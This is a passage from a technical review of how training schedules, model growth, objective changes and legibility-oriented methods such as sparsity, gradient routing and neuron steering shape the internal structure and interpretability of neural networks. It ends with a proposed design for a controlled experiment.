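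### Grown models as loosely looped models

A looped model applies one block of layers several times, so its repeated layers always share weights. In a grown model, the copied layers start with the same weights but can diverge during training. Saunshi and colleagues found that the copies' weights were still similar at the end of training, and conjectured that grown models reason better because they work somewhat like looped models.

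*From Growing to Looping* (Kapl, Angelis and colleagues, 2026) compared LIDAS with two looped models of the same effective depth. One applied the same four layers six times. The other had four separate layers at each end and applied four middle layers four times. All three models relied more on late layers than an ordinary model did, and in all three, attention's contribution rose and fell every four layers. This cycle is expected in a looped model, which reuses the same layers, but the grown model's layers could have lost it during training.

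Swapping a single pair of layers badly damaged the fully looped model, but the version with separate input and output layers was about as robust as LIDAS. This supports the more specific view that a grown model has distinct layers for reading the input and producing the output, with something close to a loop between them.

In a more direct test, the researchers ran a four-layer block from the middle of each model again before passing its output on, although the models had not been trained to loop. This as much as doubled the grown models' accuracy on a task that requires copying a word from a repeated sequence. The first repetition helped most, two repetitions usually gave the best result, and further ones often did harm. The ordinary model rarely benefited. Growth had apparently produced a block that could improve on its own output when run again, a property that cannot be inferred from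 the loss or the final architecture.

Ordinary models can acquire some of this ability late in training. In another experiment, the last 15% of training included more maths text, and a middle block ran twice. LIDAS then scored 17.4% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, compared with 13.3% after the same training without the repetition. The ordinary model scored 12.6%, compared with 10.6%.

The resemblance to looping does not explain the gains on maths word problems, because the looped models scored 3.4% and 6.9% on these, compared with 13.6% for the ordinary model in the same study. The looped models had at most half as many separate layers, which may have limited what they could learn. Models with similar internal patterns can therefore have very different abilities.

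### Whether the pattern outlasts growth

The clearest test of persistence comes from image models. Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues trained masked autoencoders, which see a quarter of an image's patches and learn to reconstruct the rest. One network grew by stacking, following the schedule in the table, and then continued training to step 500,000. It gained its last layers at step 35,710, so it spent about 93% of training at full depth. The researchers compared it with an ordinary network of the same architecture trained for the same number of steps. Growing the network saved only 2% of the computation.

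The researchers examined how far across the image each patch directs its attention:

distance(*q*) = Σₖ *A*(*q*, *k*) ‖*p*ₖ − *p*_q‖ / *d*_max

Here *A*(*q*, *k*) is the share of attention that patch *q* gives to patch *k*, *p* is a patch's position, and *d*_max is the largest distance between any two patches. They also measured how widely attention was spread and how much it depended on the position of the patch it came from.

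At step 50,000, these measures followed a four-layer cycle in networks grown by any of the three methods. In the first layer of each group, all patches attended broadly and in much the same way. By the third layer, each patch attended mostly to its own surroundings, and in the fourth, attention began to broaden again. Ordinary networks had no such regular cycle.

The cycle was still recognisable at step 500,000, although it was weaker in the later layers. By then the weights of the last two groups of layers, which had been the most alike at step 50,000, were much less similar, and the overall pattern of weight similarity had become close to that of the ordinary network. A researcher who compared only weights might have concluded that the effect of growth had almost disappeared.

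This is strong evidence that a brief early phase can have a lasting effect on how a network divides its work. The pattern persisted even though weight decay acted throughout and the learning rate was still close to its peak when growth ended, conditions that erase some other effects of training. One possible reason is that the arrangement already worked well, so gradient descent could have reduced the error only slightly by changing it.

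However, the 500,000-step comparison of attention involves only one grown network and one ordinary network. The error bars for accuracy come from training the final classifier three times on the same frozen network, so they don't measure differences between pretraining runs. The cycle appeared at step 50,000 with three growth methods and two model sizes, so it is unlikely to be an accident, but its persistence still needs testing with more seeds.

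A four-layer pattern can also appear without growth. Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues trained another image model at full depth to imitate a fixed teacher. When they tested its layers one at a time, accuracy rose in steps roughly every four layers, even though they had not copied any layers.

The objective also affects how growth changes a network. DINOv3 trains a network to match the outputs of a slowly updated copy of itself. In networks grown with this method, attention went from local to broad at an earlier layer than in an ordinary network, and there was no pronounced four-layer cycle. In both kinds of image model, growth made the early layers more influential and many late layers less so, the opposite of what Kapl and colleagues found in language models.

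The cycle also doesn't guarantee better performance. All three growth methods produced it in the masked autoencoders. But at step 50,000, a classifier trained on the MIDAS network was 59.6% accurate, compared with 60.3% for the ordinary network and 63.6% for stacking. A better learning-rate schedule raised the ordinary network's accuracy to 64.0%, and stacking was then only half a point higher. After 500,000 steps and fine-tuning the whole network, the ordinary version scored 85.7% and the stacked version 85.6%.

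The two networks still behaved differently at 500,000 steps. With half of each image blanked out, the stacked network kept about 75% of its normal accuracy and the ordinary one about 52%, although they were less than a point apart on complete images. The researchers don't show that the attention cycle caused this robustness. Repeating the test after shuffling the cycle's layers or forcing their attention to be more uniform would help to establish a connection.

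### Easier to interpret, or only different

A repeated pattern could save researchers work. If the third layer of every group does the same kind of job, understanding one such layer would help them understand the others. They could also use the schedule to decide where to look before training began, much as they can with an inherited induction circuit. In an ordinary network, they have no comparable way to predict which of its 24 layers will have similar roles.

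But layers with similar roles need not detect the same features. The attention measures describe only where a layer attends, so two layers could both attend locally while one detects edges and the other detects eyes. In the language models, the third layer of each group also depended on almost every layer before it, which could make circuits harder to trace. If neighbouring groups can partly perform each other's functions, removing one may have little effect, and an ablation would then understate that group's importance.

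So far, the evidence shows that grown models are different and more regular, but it doesn't show that people can understand them more easily. A fair test would be to train a single sparse autoencoder on the corresponding layers of all the groups and check how many features the groups share. The comparison should include ordinary networks and several seeds, because even autoencoders trained on the same network find different features. Researchers could also work out a circuit in one group, predict its counterpart in the next, and test the prediction by activation patching.

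### From the next word to filling in blanks

An objective can change much more abruptly than a network's depth. A masked diffusion model learns to restore hidden tokens, as BERT does, rather than predict the next token, and it generates text by filling in blanks over several rounds. Training one from scratch takes a lot of compute, so developers sometimes convert an existing next-token model by continuing its training with the masked diffusion objective.

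*Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Kong, Lee and Jo, 2026) examines two such conversions, from Qwen2.5 to Dream and from LLaMA-2 to DiffuLLaMA. All four models have about 7 billion weights. Two of the four test tasks depend mainly on earlier text. In one, the model chooses the right name in sentences like the one about John and Mary, and in the other, it gives a year later than one already mentioned. The remaining two tasks depend on the whole answer or on later text. In Countdown, the model combines given numbers to reach a target, and in the infilling task, it fills in a missing phrase in the middle of a passage.

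For each model and task, the researchers altered the prompt so that the correct answer changed, and estimated how much each connection between components contributed to the difference in output. They kept the 1,000 connections with the largest estimated effects, using only examples that both models in a pair answered correctly. They then measured how many connections the pair shared:

overlap = |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|

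*A* and *B* are the two sets of connections. An overlap of 0.193, for example, means that about 324 of each model's 1,000 connections are also in the other's set. They also calculated the average layer of the important components. The table converts their overlaps into numbers of shared connections:

| Task | Conversion | Shared connections, out of 1,000 | Average layer before | Average layer after |
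|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a name | Qwen to Dream | 324 | 17.5 | 20.4 |
| | LLaMA to DiffuLLaMA | 162 | 18.2 | 19.8 |
| Later year | Qwen to Dream | 450 | 18.7 | 14.4 |
| | LLaMA to DiffuLLaMA | 102 | 17.3 | 11.7 |
| Countdown | Qwen to Dream | 16 | 16.5 | 4.8 |
| | LLaMA to DiffuLLaMA | 62 | 17.1 | 5.3 |
| Infilling | Qwen to Dream | 367 | 13.7 | 3.8 |
| | LLaMA to DiffuLLaMA | 35 | 13.1 | 3.9 |

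Kong and colleagues conclude that conversion keeps old circuits that suit the new objective and reorganises the rest. The change in depth fits this account well. For Countdown and infilling, the important computation moved 9 to 12 layers earlier in both pairs, while for the name task it moved slightly later. The pattern held even when the researchers kept as few as 50 connections.

However, Dream kept more of Qwen's connections for infilling than for choosing a name, even though infilling was supposed to require more reorganisation. A circuit can apparently keep many of its old connections while most of its influence moves elsewhere.

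Ablation confirmed that the surviving connections matter. Removing the ones that both models used for the name task cut accuracy to 28.1%, while removing the same number of unshared ones left it at 92.4%. The larger overlaps were probably inherited, since separately trained models seldom use the same head for the same function.

Conversion also seems to have made individual components less specialised. In the original models, a few heads strongly favoured people's names during the name task. In the converted models, more components contributed evidence for the name, each with a weaker preference. Interpretability methods for finding a single head with a single job may work less well after conversion. The evidence for reduced specialisation comes from translating each component's output directly into words, which can miss information that later layers use in another form.

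The study can't show that the objective alone caused these changes, because the training data and the way the models generate text changed at the same time. A useful comparison would be to give the original models the same amount of further next-token training on the new data. Another would be to examine diffusion models trained from scratch. If those models also handle Countdown in their early layers, the arrangement comes from diffusion and doesn't depend on the converted models' earlier training. If they don't, it may depend on switching from one objective to the other.

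### Penalties that matter only early

A smaller change of objective is to add a penalty to the loss for part of training, as Chen and colleagues did with grammatical attention in BERT. In *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) trained image classifiers with a similar term in the loss that discouraged or encouraged class-selective neurons. These neurons respond mainly to one class of image and are easy for people to label. Discouraging them did little harm to accuracy and sometimes improved it, while encouraging them reduced it. Neurons that are easy to interpret are therefore not necessarily important to the network.

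Ranadive and colleagues (2023), in *On the Special Role of Class-Selective Neurons in Early Training*, investigated why these neurons exist. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, they appeared during the first few epochs and then became much less common. Removing them was harmful in that early period. A penalty that suppressed them from the start impaired training, but the same penalty applied later had little effect on final accuracy. The class-selective neurons in a finished network therefore seem to remain from an early stage when they were necessary for training. It is less clear why Leavitt and Morcos could discourage them throughout training with so little harm, though they used different networks and datasets.

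The timing of ordinary regularisation also matters. In *Time Matters in Regularizing Deep Networks*, Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2019) switched weight decay and random alterations to the images on or off at different points in training. Image classifiers trained with them only in the early phase generalised about as well as those trained with them throughout, while introducing them after that phase brought little benefit. This doesn't always hold, since in grokking much of weight decay's effect comes late in training.

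## Designing a training schedule for interpretability

Developers grow networks mainly to save computation or improve reasoning, and most curricula are designed to improve accuracy, so any gain in interpretability is a by-product. A smaller group of researchers has deliberately tried to make networks easier to understand. To judge how well they succeeded, we need a way to measure interpretability and to tell whether an improvement came from the path of training.

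### Measures of legibility

One measure of interpretability is the size of the smallest circuit that can perform a task. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) hold every component outside a candidate circuit at its average activation. They search for the fewest components that keep the task loss at 0.15, or about 86% probability on the right answer, and count the nonzero weights connecting them. Circuit sizes need to be compared at the same loss because any network has a tiny circuit that does the task badly.

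Another measure is the number of features per neuron. A neuron is monosemantic if it responds to one feature and polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated ones. Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022), in *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, score neuron *i* by

*r*ᵢ = maxⱼ *h*ᵢ(*F*ⱼ) / Σⱼ max(0, *h*ᵢ(*F*ⱼ))

Here *h*ᵢ(*F*ⱼ) is the neuron's activation when only feature *j* is present, at full strength. A neuron that responds to one feature scores 1, and one that responds equally to ten scores 0.1. Computing the score requires a complete list of the features, which nobody has for a language model.

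Researchers can also measure how much the circuits for two tasks overlap, using the same ratio that Kong and colleagues used to compare models before and after conversion. Low overlap makes it easier to study or remove one ability without disturbing another, but it is desirable only when the tasks are unrelated. A network that used separate circuits to add pencils and to add chickens would have low overlap, but it would be fractured in Kumar and colleagues' sense.

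The most demanding measure is how well people can predict a network's behaviour from an explanation of its internals. Nainani (2024), in *Evaluating Brain-Inspired Modular Training in Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, argues that anyone who understands part of a network should be able to predict how its outputs will change. One way to score this is

gain = (*p*_explained − *p*_baseline) / (1 − *p*_baseline)

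where *p*_explained is the share of outputs people predict correctly with the explanation, and *p*_baseline is the share they predict from ordinary behaviour alone. If the explanation raises accuracy from 60% to 90%, the gain is 75%.

These measures can disagree. Manning-Coe and colleagues' most compressible networks, for example, had the least specialised neurons.

### Temporary pressure and permanent constraint

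A training schedule can apply pressure towards legibility throughout training or for only part of it. Permanent pressure changes which solutions are best, so a network may reach a legible one whatever path it takes. If the pressure is temporary, the final objective is the same as in ordinary training, so any lasting difference must come from the path.

The two-weight network shows how a temporary pressure can have a permanent effect. Suppose we want its weights to be equal and add the penalty ½μ(*w*₁ − *w*₂)² to the loss. The quantity *c* = *w*₁² − *w*₂², which otherwise stays constant under gradient flow, then shrinks:

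*c*(*t*) = *c*(0) exp(−2μ*t*)

For a run from (2, 1) with μ = 0.5, *c* falls from 3 to about 0.02 in five units of time. If we then remove the penalty, the run ends near (1.005, 0.995) instead of (1.82, 0.55). The effect lasts because all the solutions on the curve have the same loss, so nothing moves the weights back. If unequal weights gave even a slightly lower loss, further training would gradually undo the effect.

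### Steering neurons towards single features

Jermyn and colleagues found a temporary training pressure that makes small networks easier to interpret. In their main task, a network must recover 512 features from a compressed version containing only 64 numbers. Each feature is present in one example out of 64, so about eight are active at a time. The main networks have 1,024 hidden neurons, each of which outputs zero unless its weighted input plus an adjustable number, the bias, is positive.

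Networks trained at different learning rates reached the same loss but worked differently. At low rates, many neurons responded to most of the features. At the highest rate, 503 of the 512 features had exactly one monosemantic neuron each, and five more had two. These monosemantic neurons had negative biases. Compression makes absent features look faintly present, and a negative bias keeps a neuron from activating until the signal is strong enough to indicate that its feature is present.

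Jermyn and colleagues used this observation to steer training:

1. They started every bias near −1, so that no neuron responded at first and no gradient reached the weights.
2. They applied weight decay to the biases alone, which moved them slowly towards zero until neurons began to respond and learning started.
3. They switched the decay off for the last half of training.

When the starting bias was negative enough, 30–50% of neurons became monosemantic, or 0.6 to 1 monosemantic neurons per feature. This worked even at low learning rates, and the loss was about the same as without steering. A permanent penalty on activations gave similar results at its best setting but harmed performance if it was too strong.

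This is good evidence of a path effect, because the extra pressure was absent for half of training and the monosemantic neurons remained. However, steered networks with 256 to 512 neurons had slightly higher loss than unsteered ones, while those with more than 512 had slightly lower loss. Monosemanticity therefore seems to hurt performance least when there are more neurons than features, but extra neurons require more computation. Jermyn and colleagues tried to reduce that computation by removing connections, but performance fell sharply.

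The method was also fragile. On a harder task, which required the absolute difference between two sets of features, it needed either a slow decay or a high learning rate in addition to a negative starting bias, probably because the biases otherwise passed through the useful range before the network had learned much. The experiments covered many learning rates, network widths and feature frequencies, but Jermyn and colleagues report no comparison between seeds.

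In this case, the score did track how well the researchers understood the networks. Jermyn and colleagues could explain the most monosemantic networks almost completely, including the roughly 65 remaining polysemantic neurons, which together raised every output slightly. They could not work out the algorithm in the most polysemantic networks, even though they knew all the features in advance.

### Weight-sparse transformers

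Gao and colleagues at OpenAI made language models easier to interpret by removing most of their connections. They trained transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. The share of weights they kept usually fell steadily over the first half of training and then stayed fixed. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

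On 20 simple coding tasks, the circuits in a sparse model were about one-sixteenth the size of those in a dense model with the same overall loss. The circuit that determines whether to close a piece of text with a single or a double quotation mark needs only nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, another records which kind it is, and an attention head copies that information to the end of the text.

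Another circuit tracks whether a list is inside another list. It averages a signal for "open bracket" over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues predicted from this that a very long list would dilute the average and make the model close too few brackets. The full model failed this way, as did dense models of similar ability. This is stronger evidence of understanding than a small circuit alone, because the explanation predicted a mistake that nobody had noticed.

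A follow-up paper, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), found that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models could be explained one at a time, far more than in dense models such as Pythia-70M.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation, both to train and to run, as dense models of comparable ability. If the total number of weights stays the same, setting more of them to zero makes the model more legible but less capable. Making the model larger while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improves both legibility and capability, but Gao and colleagues had trouble preserving legibility beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They don't expect sparse models ever to match the most capable dense ones.

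Researchers have suggested using sparse models to study dense ones. In a preliminary experiment, they trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with small "bridge" networks that translate activations between the two. When they edited the sparse model's representation of which kind of quotation mark had opened a quotation and translated the edit into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to close the quotation with the other kind.

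The constraint tightens gradually, as in a curriculum, but stays in place to the end of training, so the legible circuits are not evidence of a path effect. Gao and colleagues found that tightening slowly made training work substantially better, although some schedules that tightened within the first few steps reached a similar final loss. They also found a bug that made the embeddings and biases become sparse rather suddenly midway through training. Fixing it made the models very slightly less capable and less interpretable, so they left it in. The path may therefore have a small effect, but these comparisons don't isolate it.

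### Confining knowledge to chosen parts

Gradient routing controls where in a network learning happens. In its simplest form, it multiplies each update by a mask that depends on the training example:

*w* ← *w* − η *m*(*x*) ⊙ ∇L(*w*; *x*)

The mask *m*(*x*) has one entry per weight, which is 1 if example *x* may change that weight and 0 otherwise. The symbol ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. The loss stays the same, so the network still learns from every example, but chosen examples can change only chosen weights.

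Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues introduced the method in *Gradient Routing* (2024), in a version that masks the gradients of activations. They trained a network to compress images of digits into a code of 32 numbers and reconstruct the images from it, routing the digits 0–4 to the first half of the code and 5–9 to the second. New decoders that read only the second half could reconstruct 5–9 but produced nearly the same image for every digit from 0 to 4. The result was consistent across 20 runs.

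Routing a few words can also affect where a network represents related ones. In a language model with 303 million weights, Cloud and colleagues routed predictions of the word "California" to a single dimension of the activations. Words such as "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento" became associated with the same dimension, although they had not been routed. The researchers call this absorption. Once the chosen region contains a useful feature, it already reduces the error on related examples, so the rest of the network gets a weaker training signal to learn that feature again.

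In a model with 700 million weights, researchers routed 20 words related to virology to 80 neurons in each of eight layers and later deleted those neurons. The loss rose by 1.69 on text relevant to bioweapons, but it rose by 1.94 on ordinary text. After brief retraining on ordinary text and then on two of the bioweapons-related texts, the loss was still 0.18 above its original level on bioweapons-related text and 0.03 above it on ordinary text. The targeted knowledge was therefore harder to restore, but the model had also relied heavily on the deleted neurons for ordinary text.

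In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) reduced this damage by masking the weight updates directly, as in the formula, and by switching off the reserved region on general text. They used this method to make biology knowledge removable from a model with 254 million weights, trained on Wikipedia. Learning general knowledge took about 6% more computation. After they deleted the region, the model needed 92 million tokens of biology text to relearn what it had lost, compared with 13 million for a model whose knowledge had been suppressed after training.

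Other researchers have adapted the idea. *Memorization Sinks* (2025) confines memorised passages to removable neurons. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) moves hazardous knowledge into removable "experts", subnetworks that a model activates only for some tokens. It does this in a separate training phase, with the shared parts of the model frozen.

With routing, researchers know where to find a certain kind of knowledge, but not how that part of the network works. Cloud et al. and Shilov et al. kept the masks in place throughout the main training run, so the separation may depend on them. The relearning test doesn't settle this, because it measures how hard deleted knowledge is to recover. To test the effect of the path, researchers would need to lift the masks partway through training and check whether the two kinds of knowledge stay separate.

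### Penalising long connections

Brain-inspired modular training gives each neuron a position in space and makes long connections expensive. Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023), in *Seeing is Believing*, train networks on

loss = prediction loss + λ Σ *d*ᵢⱼ |*w*ᵢⱼ|

where *d*ᵢⱼ is the distance between neurons *i* and *j* and *w*ᵢⱼ is the weight that connects them (a similar term covers the biases). Every 200 steps, the procedure also swaps neurons within a layer if this shortens their connections. In a typical run, λ was 0.001 for the first 5,000 steps, 0.01 for the next 10,000 and 0.001 for the last 5,000.

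When a task consisted of two unrelated formulas, the network split visibly into two separate parts. A network trained on addition modulo 59 formed three modules and reached 100% accuracy, but removing any one of them reduced accuracy to between 15% and 34%. The method lowered accuracy on handwritten digits by half a percentage point. On one formula, it raised the loss by a factor of about 11, but only to 0.0013.

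Some of this legibility comes only from a better layout. Swapping two neurons along with all their weights changes the diagram of the network but not its computation. Removing connections does simplify the network, and Nainani's comparison suggests that it helps. Nainani trained five digit classifiers, each with a different combination of the method's ingredients, then searched each for the neurons that detect closed loops, such as those that distinguish an 8 from a 3. The full method gave sparser, better circuits and a faster search. But Nainani trained only one network per combination and repeated the measurements on different samples of images, so we don't know how much the results would vary between seeds.

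Liu and colleagues varied the strength of the constraint, λ, but never reduced it to zero, so they didn't test whether the modules last once the constraint is removed. A fourth stage with λ = 0 would show whether they do.

### Choosing data to produce a structure

Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, start from a desired internal structure and work back to the training data that would produce it. They measure how some property of the network would respond if each training example counted slightly more. If χ is the table of these responses, a small change Δ*h* in the examples' weights changes the properties by about

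Δμ = χ Δ*h*

The smallest data change that should produce a desired Δμ is then

Δ*h* = χ⁺ Δμ

where χ⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of χ, a kind of inverse that also works for tables that are not square. For example, suppose one property responds to two examples with strengths 3 and 1. To raise it by 1, the formula increases the examples' weights by 0.3 and 0.1, since 3 × 0.3 + 1 × 0.1 = 1.

Wang and Murfet, of the research organisation Timaeus, first used this to control induction heads in a two-layer language model. They identified the tokens most closely linked to the induction circuit and multiplied their weight in the loss by 0, 1, 2 or 4, with four seeds per setting. Setting the weight to 0 almost entirely prevented induction heads from forming. Doubling or quadrupling it made the heads form sooner, and quadrupling it often produced three induction heads instead of the usual one or two.

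The second experiment used the bracket task of Li and colleagues, in which networks learn either to count brackets or to check their nesting. Wang and Murfet looked for training strings that would change the local learning coefficient (LLC) of one solution more than the other's, since a lower LLC should make a solution more likely. They added strings of two kinds and trained 100 networks on each dataset:

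| Training data | Average accuracy on unusual strings (near 1 for nesting, near 0 for counting) |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.31 |
| With extra strings that were almost correctly nested | 0.004 |
| With extra strings that had almost equal numbers of opening and closing brackets | 0.50 |

Both rules classify all the added strings in the same way, so the data never distinguished between the rules. This is strong evidence that small changes to the data can determine which algorithm a network learns. The evidence for the theory is more mixed. The almost-nested strings raised the LLC of the nesting solution, as intended. The almost-equal strings had the intended outcome, but they were supposed to raise the LLC of the counting solution. Instead, they lowered the LLC of both solutions, and lowered that of nesting more.

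Both experiments used the altered data throughout training, so neither tested a schedule. Wang and Murfet plan a version that adjusts the data as training proceeds. Their method also selects between structures without making either one easier to read, so a developer would first have to know which is more legible.

### Objections to engineered legibility

Further training might undo a legible structure. Gao and colleagues found that training on more tokens lowered the loss but generally enlarged the circuits, even with the sparsity constraint in force. But the four-layer attention cycle in grown image models survived more than 90% of training at full depth. A structure seems most likely to survive if it does little or no harm to the network's performance, as in Jermyn and colleagues' task. It is still unclear how often structures meet this condition in larger models. *Unboxing the Black Box*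 (2025), a review of the field, describes conflicting results on whether monosemantic neurons help or harm performance.

Features that are easy to interpret may also contribute little to the network's performance. The class-selective neurons left over in image classifiers are one example. In Jermyn and colleagues' steered networks, the highest learning rate produced some neurons with such negative biases that they almost never responded. Counting interpretable neurons can therefore be misleading, but ablation can detect the problem. When Gao and colleagues removed the few components in their circuits and left the rest of the network intact, performance on the tasks fell sharply.

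A harder problem is that a measure may stop reflecting how well people understand a network once training optimises it. For example, a network with fewer connections could pass more complicated signals through each one. Gao and colleagues found some evidence of this trade-off when they replaced each activation in a circuit with one of two values, on or off. If a circuit still works after this, researchers don't have to explain the exact strength of its signals. Models with more nonzero weights generally did better on this test, although their circuits were larger. The safest response is to train for one measure and judge the result by another, preferably by how well people can predict the network's mistakes. That is slow, since Gao and colleagues spent about a day of a researcher's time on each circuit they interpreted by hand.

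Most of this evidence comes from networks far smaller than those in everyday use. Encouragingly, Shilov and colleagues found that less of the targeted knowledge leaked into the rest of the network as models grew from 8 million to 64 million weights. But Gao and colleagues accept that capable models may do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description, in which case no schedule could make those computations easy to understand.

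A developer might also find a good schedule by trying many and keeping the best. Biderman and colleagues point out that such a schedule could work without anyone knowing why. It could still make a finished network easier to interpret, but there would be little reason to expect it to work at another scale.

### A fair test

A fair test has to separate the effect of a schedule from the effects of extra data, extra computation and chance. The two copying tasks whose circuits Bruijns and colleagues separated are a convenient example, although their schedule also changed the total amount of each task. A stricter version could train three groups of small transformers on the same examples for 10,000 steps:

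| Group | First 10,000 steps |
|---|---|
| Scheduled | Copy-last examples fall steadily from 90% of each batch to 10% |
| Shuffled schedule | The same batches in random order |
| Mixed | The same examples, regrouped so that every batch is half copy-first and half copy-last |

Over the whole phase, every group trains on equal amounts of both tasks and uses the same amount of computation. The schedule also determines which examples share a batch, so the experiment needs the second group. If the first two groups end up alike but differ from the third, the cause is the composition of the batches, not their order.

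The researchers would then reset every network's optimiser and train all the networks for another 10,000 steps on identical, evenly mixed batches in the same order. They would measure the networks then and again after 100,000 more steps. An effect that disappeared between the two measurements would be real but temporary. The researchers should use settings under which mixed training reliably succeeds, and check that the groups reach the same loss.

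Each set of starting weights should appear once in every group, so that the researchers can compare matched networks. More sets let them detect smaller effects. Suppose the difference in circuit size between matched networks, measured in doublings, has a standard deviation of 0.5. With three sets of starting weights, the average circuit would have to shrink by about 58% for the difference to be statistically significant at the 5% level. With 20 sets, a reduction of about 15% would be enough.

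The researchers should choose their measures before they see any results. The main measure could be the number of connections needed to reach a fixed loss on each task, and the second could be the overlap between the two circuits. For the prediction test, people who don't know which group a network belongs to would study it for one day, then predict its answers to unusual prompts, such as ones whose examples fit different rules. A schedule would pass if its networks had smaller circuits and more predictable answers than both control groups, and still had both advantages at the end.

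Existing studies each meet some of these conditions:

| Study | Equal data and computation | Same final phase | Repeated runs | Shuffled control | What it measured inside the network | Continuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jermyn and colleagues, steered neurons | Yes | Yes | None reported | Not relevant, since the data order was random | Features per neuron | Half of training |
| Bruijns and colleagues, copying tasks | Computation only | Yes | 100 seeds | No | Which components each task used | 30 epochs |
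| Mutlu, digit classifiers | Yes | Yes | 20 pairs | No | Similarity, not legibility | 50,000 updates in five pairs |
| LeDoux, clock arithmetic | Yes | No | Six seeds for the main orders | Yes | Frequencies | None |
| Chen and colleagues, brief suppression of grammatical attention | Yes | Yes | Three seeds | Not relevant | Grammatical attention and similarity | 297,000 steps |
| Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues, long run of a grown image model | Growth used 2% less computation | Yes | One network of each kind | Not relevant | Attention patterns | About 464,000 steps |
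| Wang and Murfet, bracket task | No, they added data | No | 100 runs per dataset | Not relevant | Which rule the network learned | None |

None of these experiments tested whether the training schedule made a network's behaviour easier for people to predict. With three groups and 20 sets of starting weights, the full test requires 60 training runs. That is practical for two-layer transformers but not for large language models, so researchers would probably have to screen schedules in small networks and repeat only the most promising ones in larger networks, with fewer sets of starting weights.
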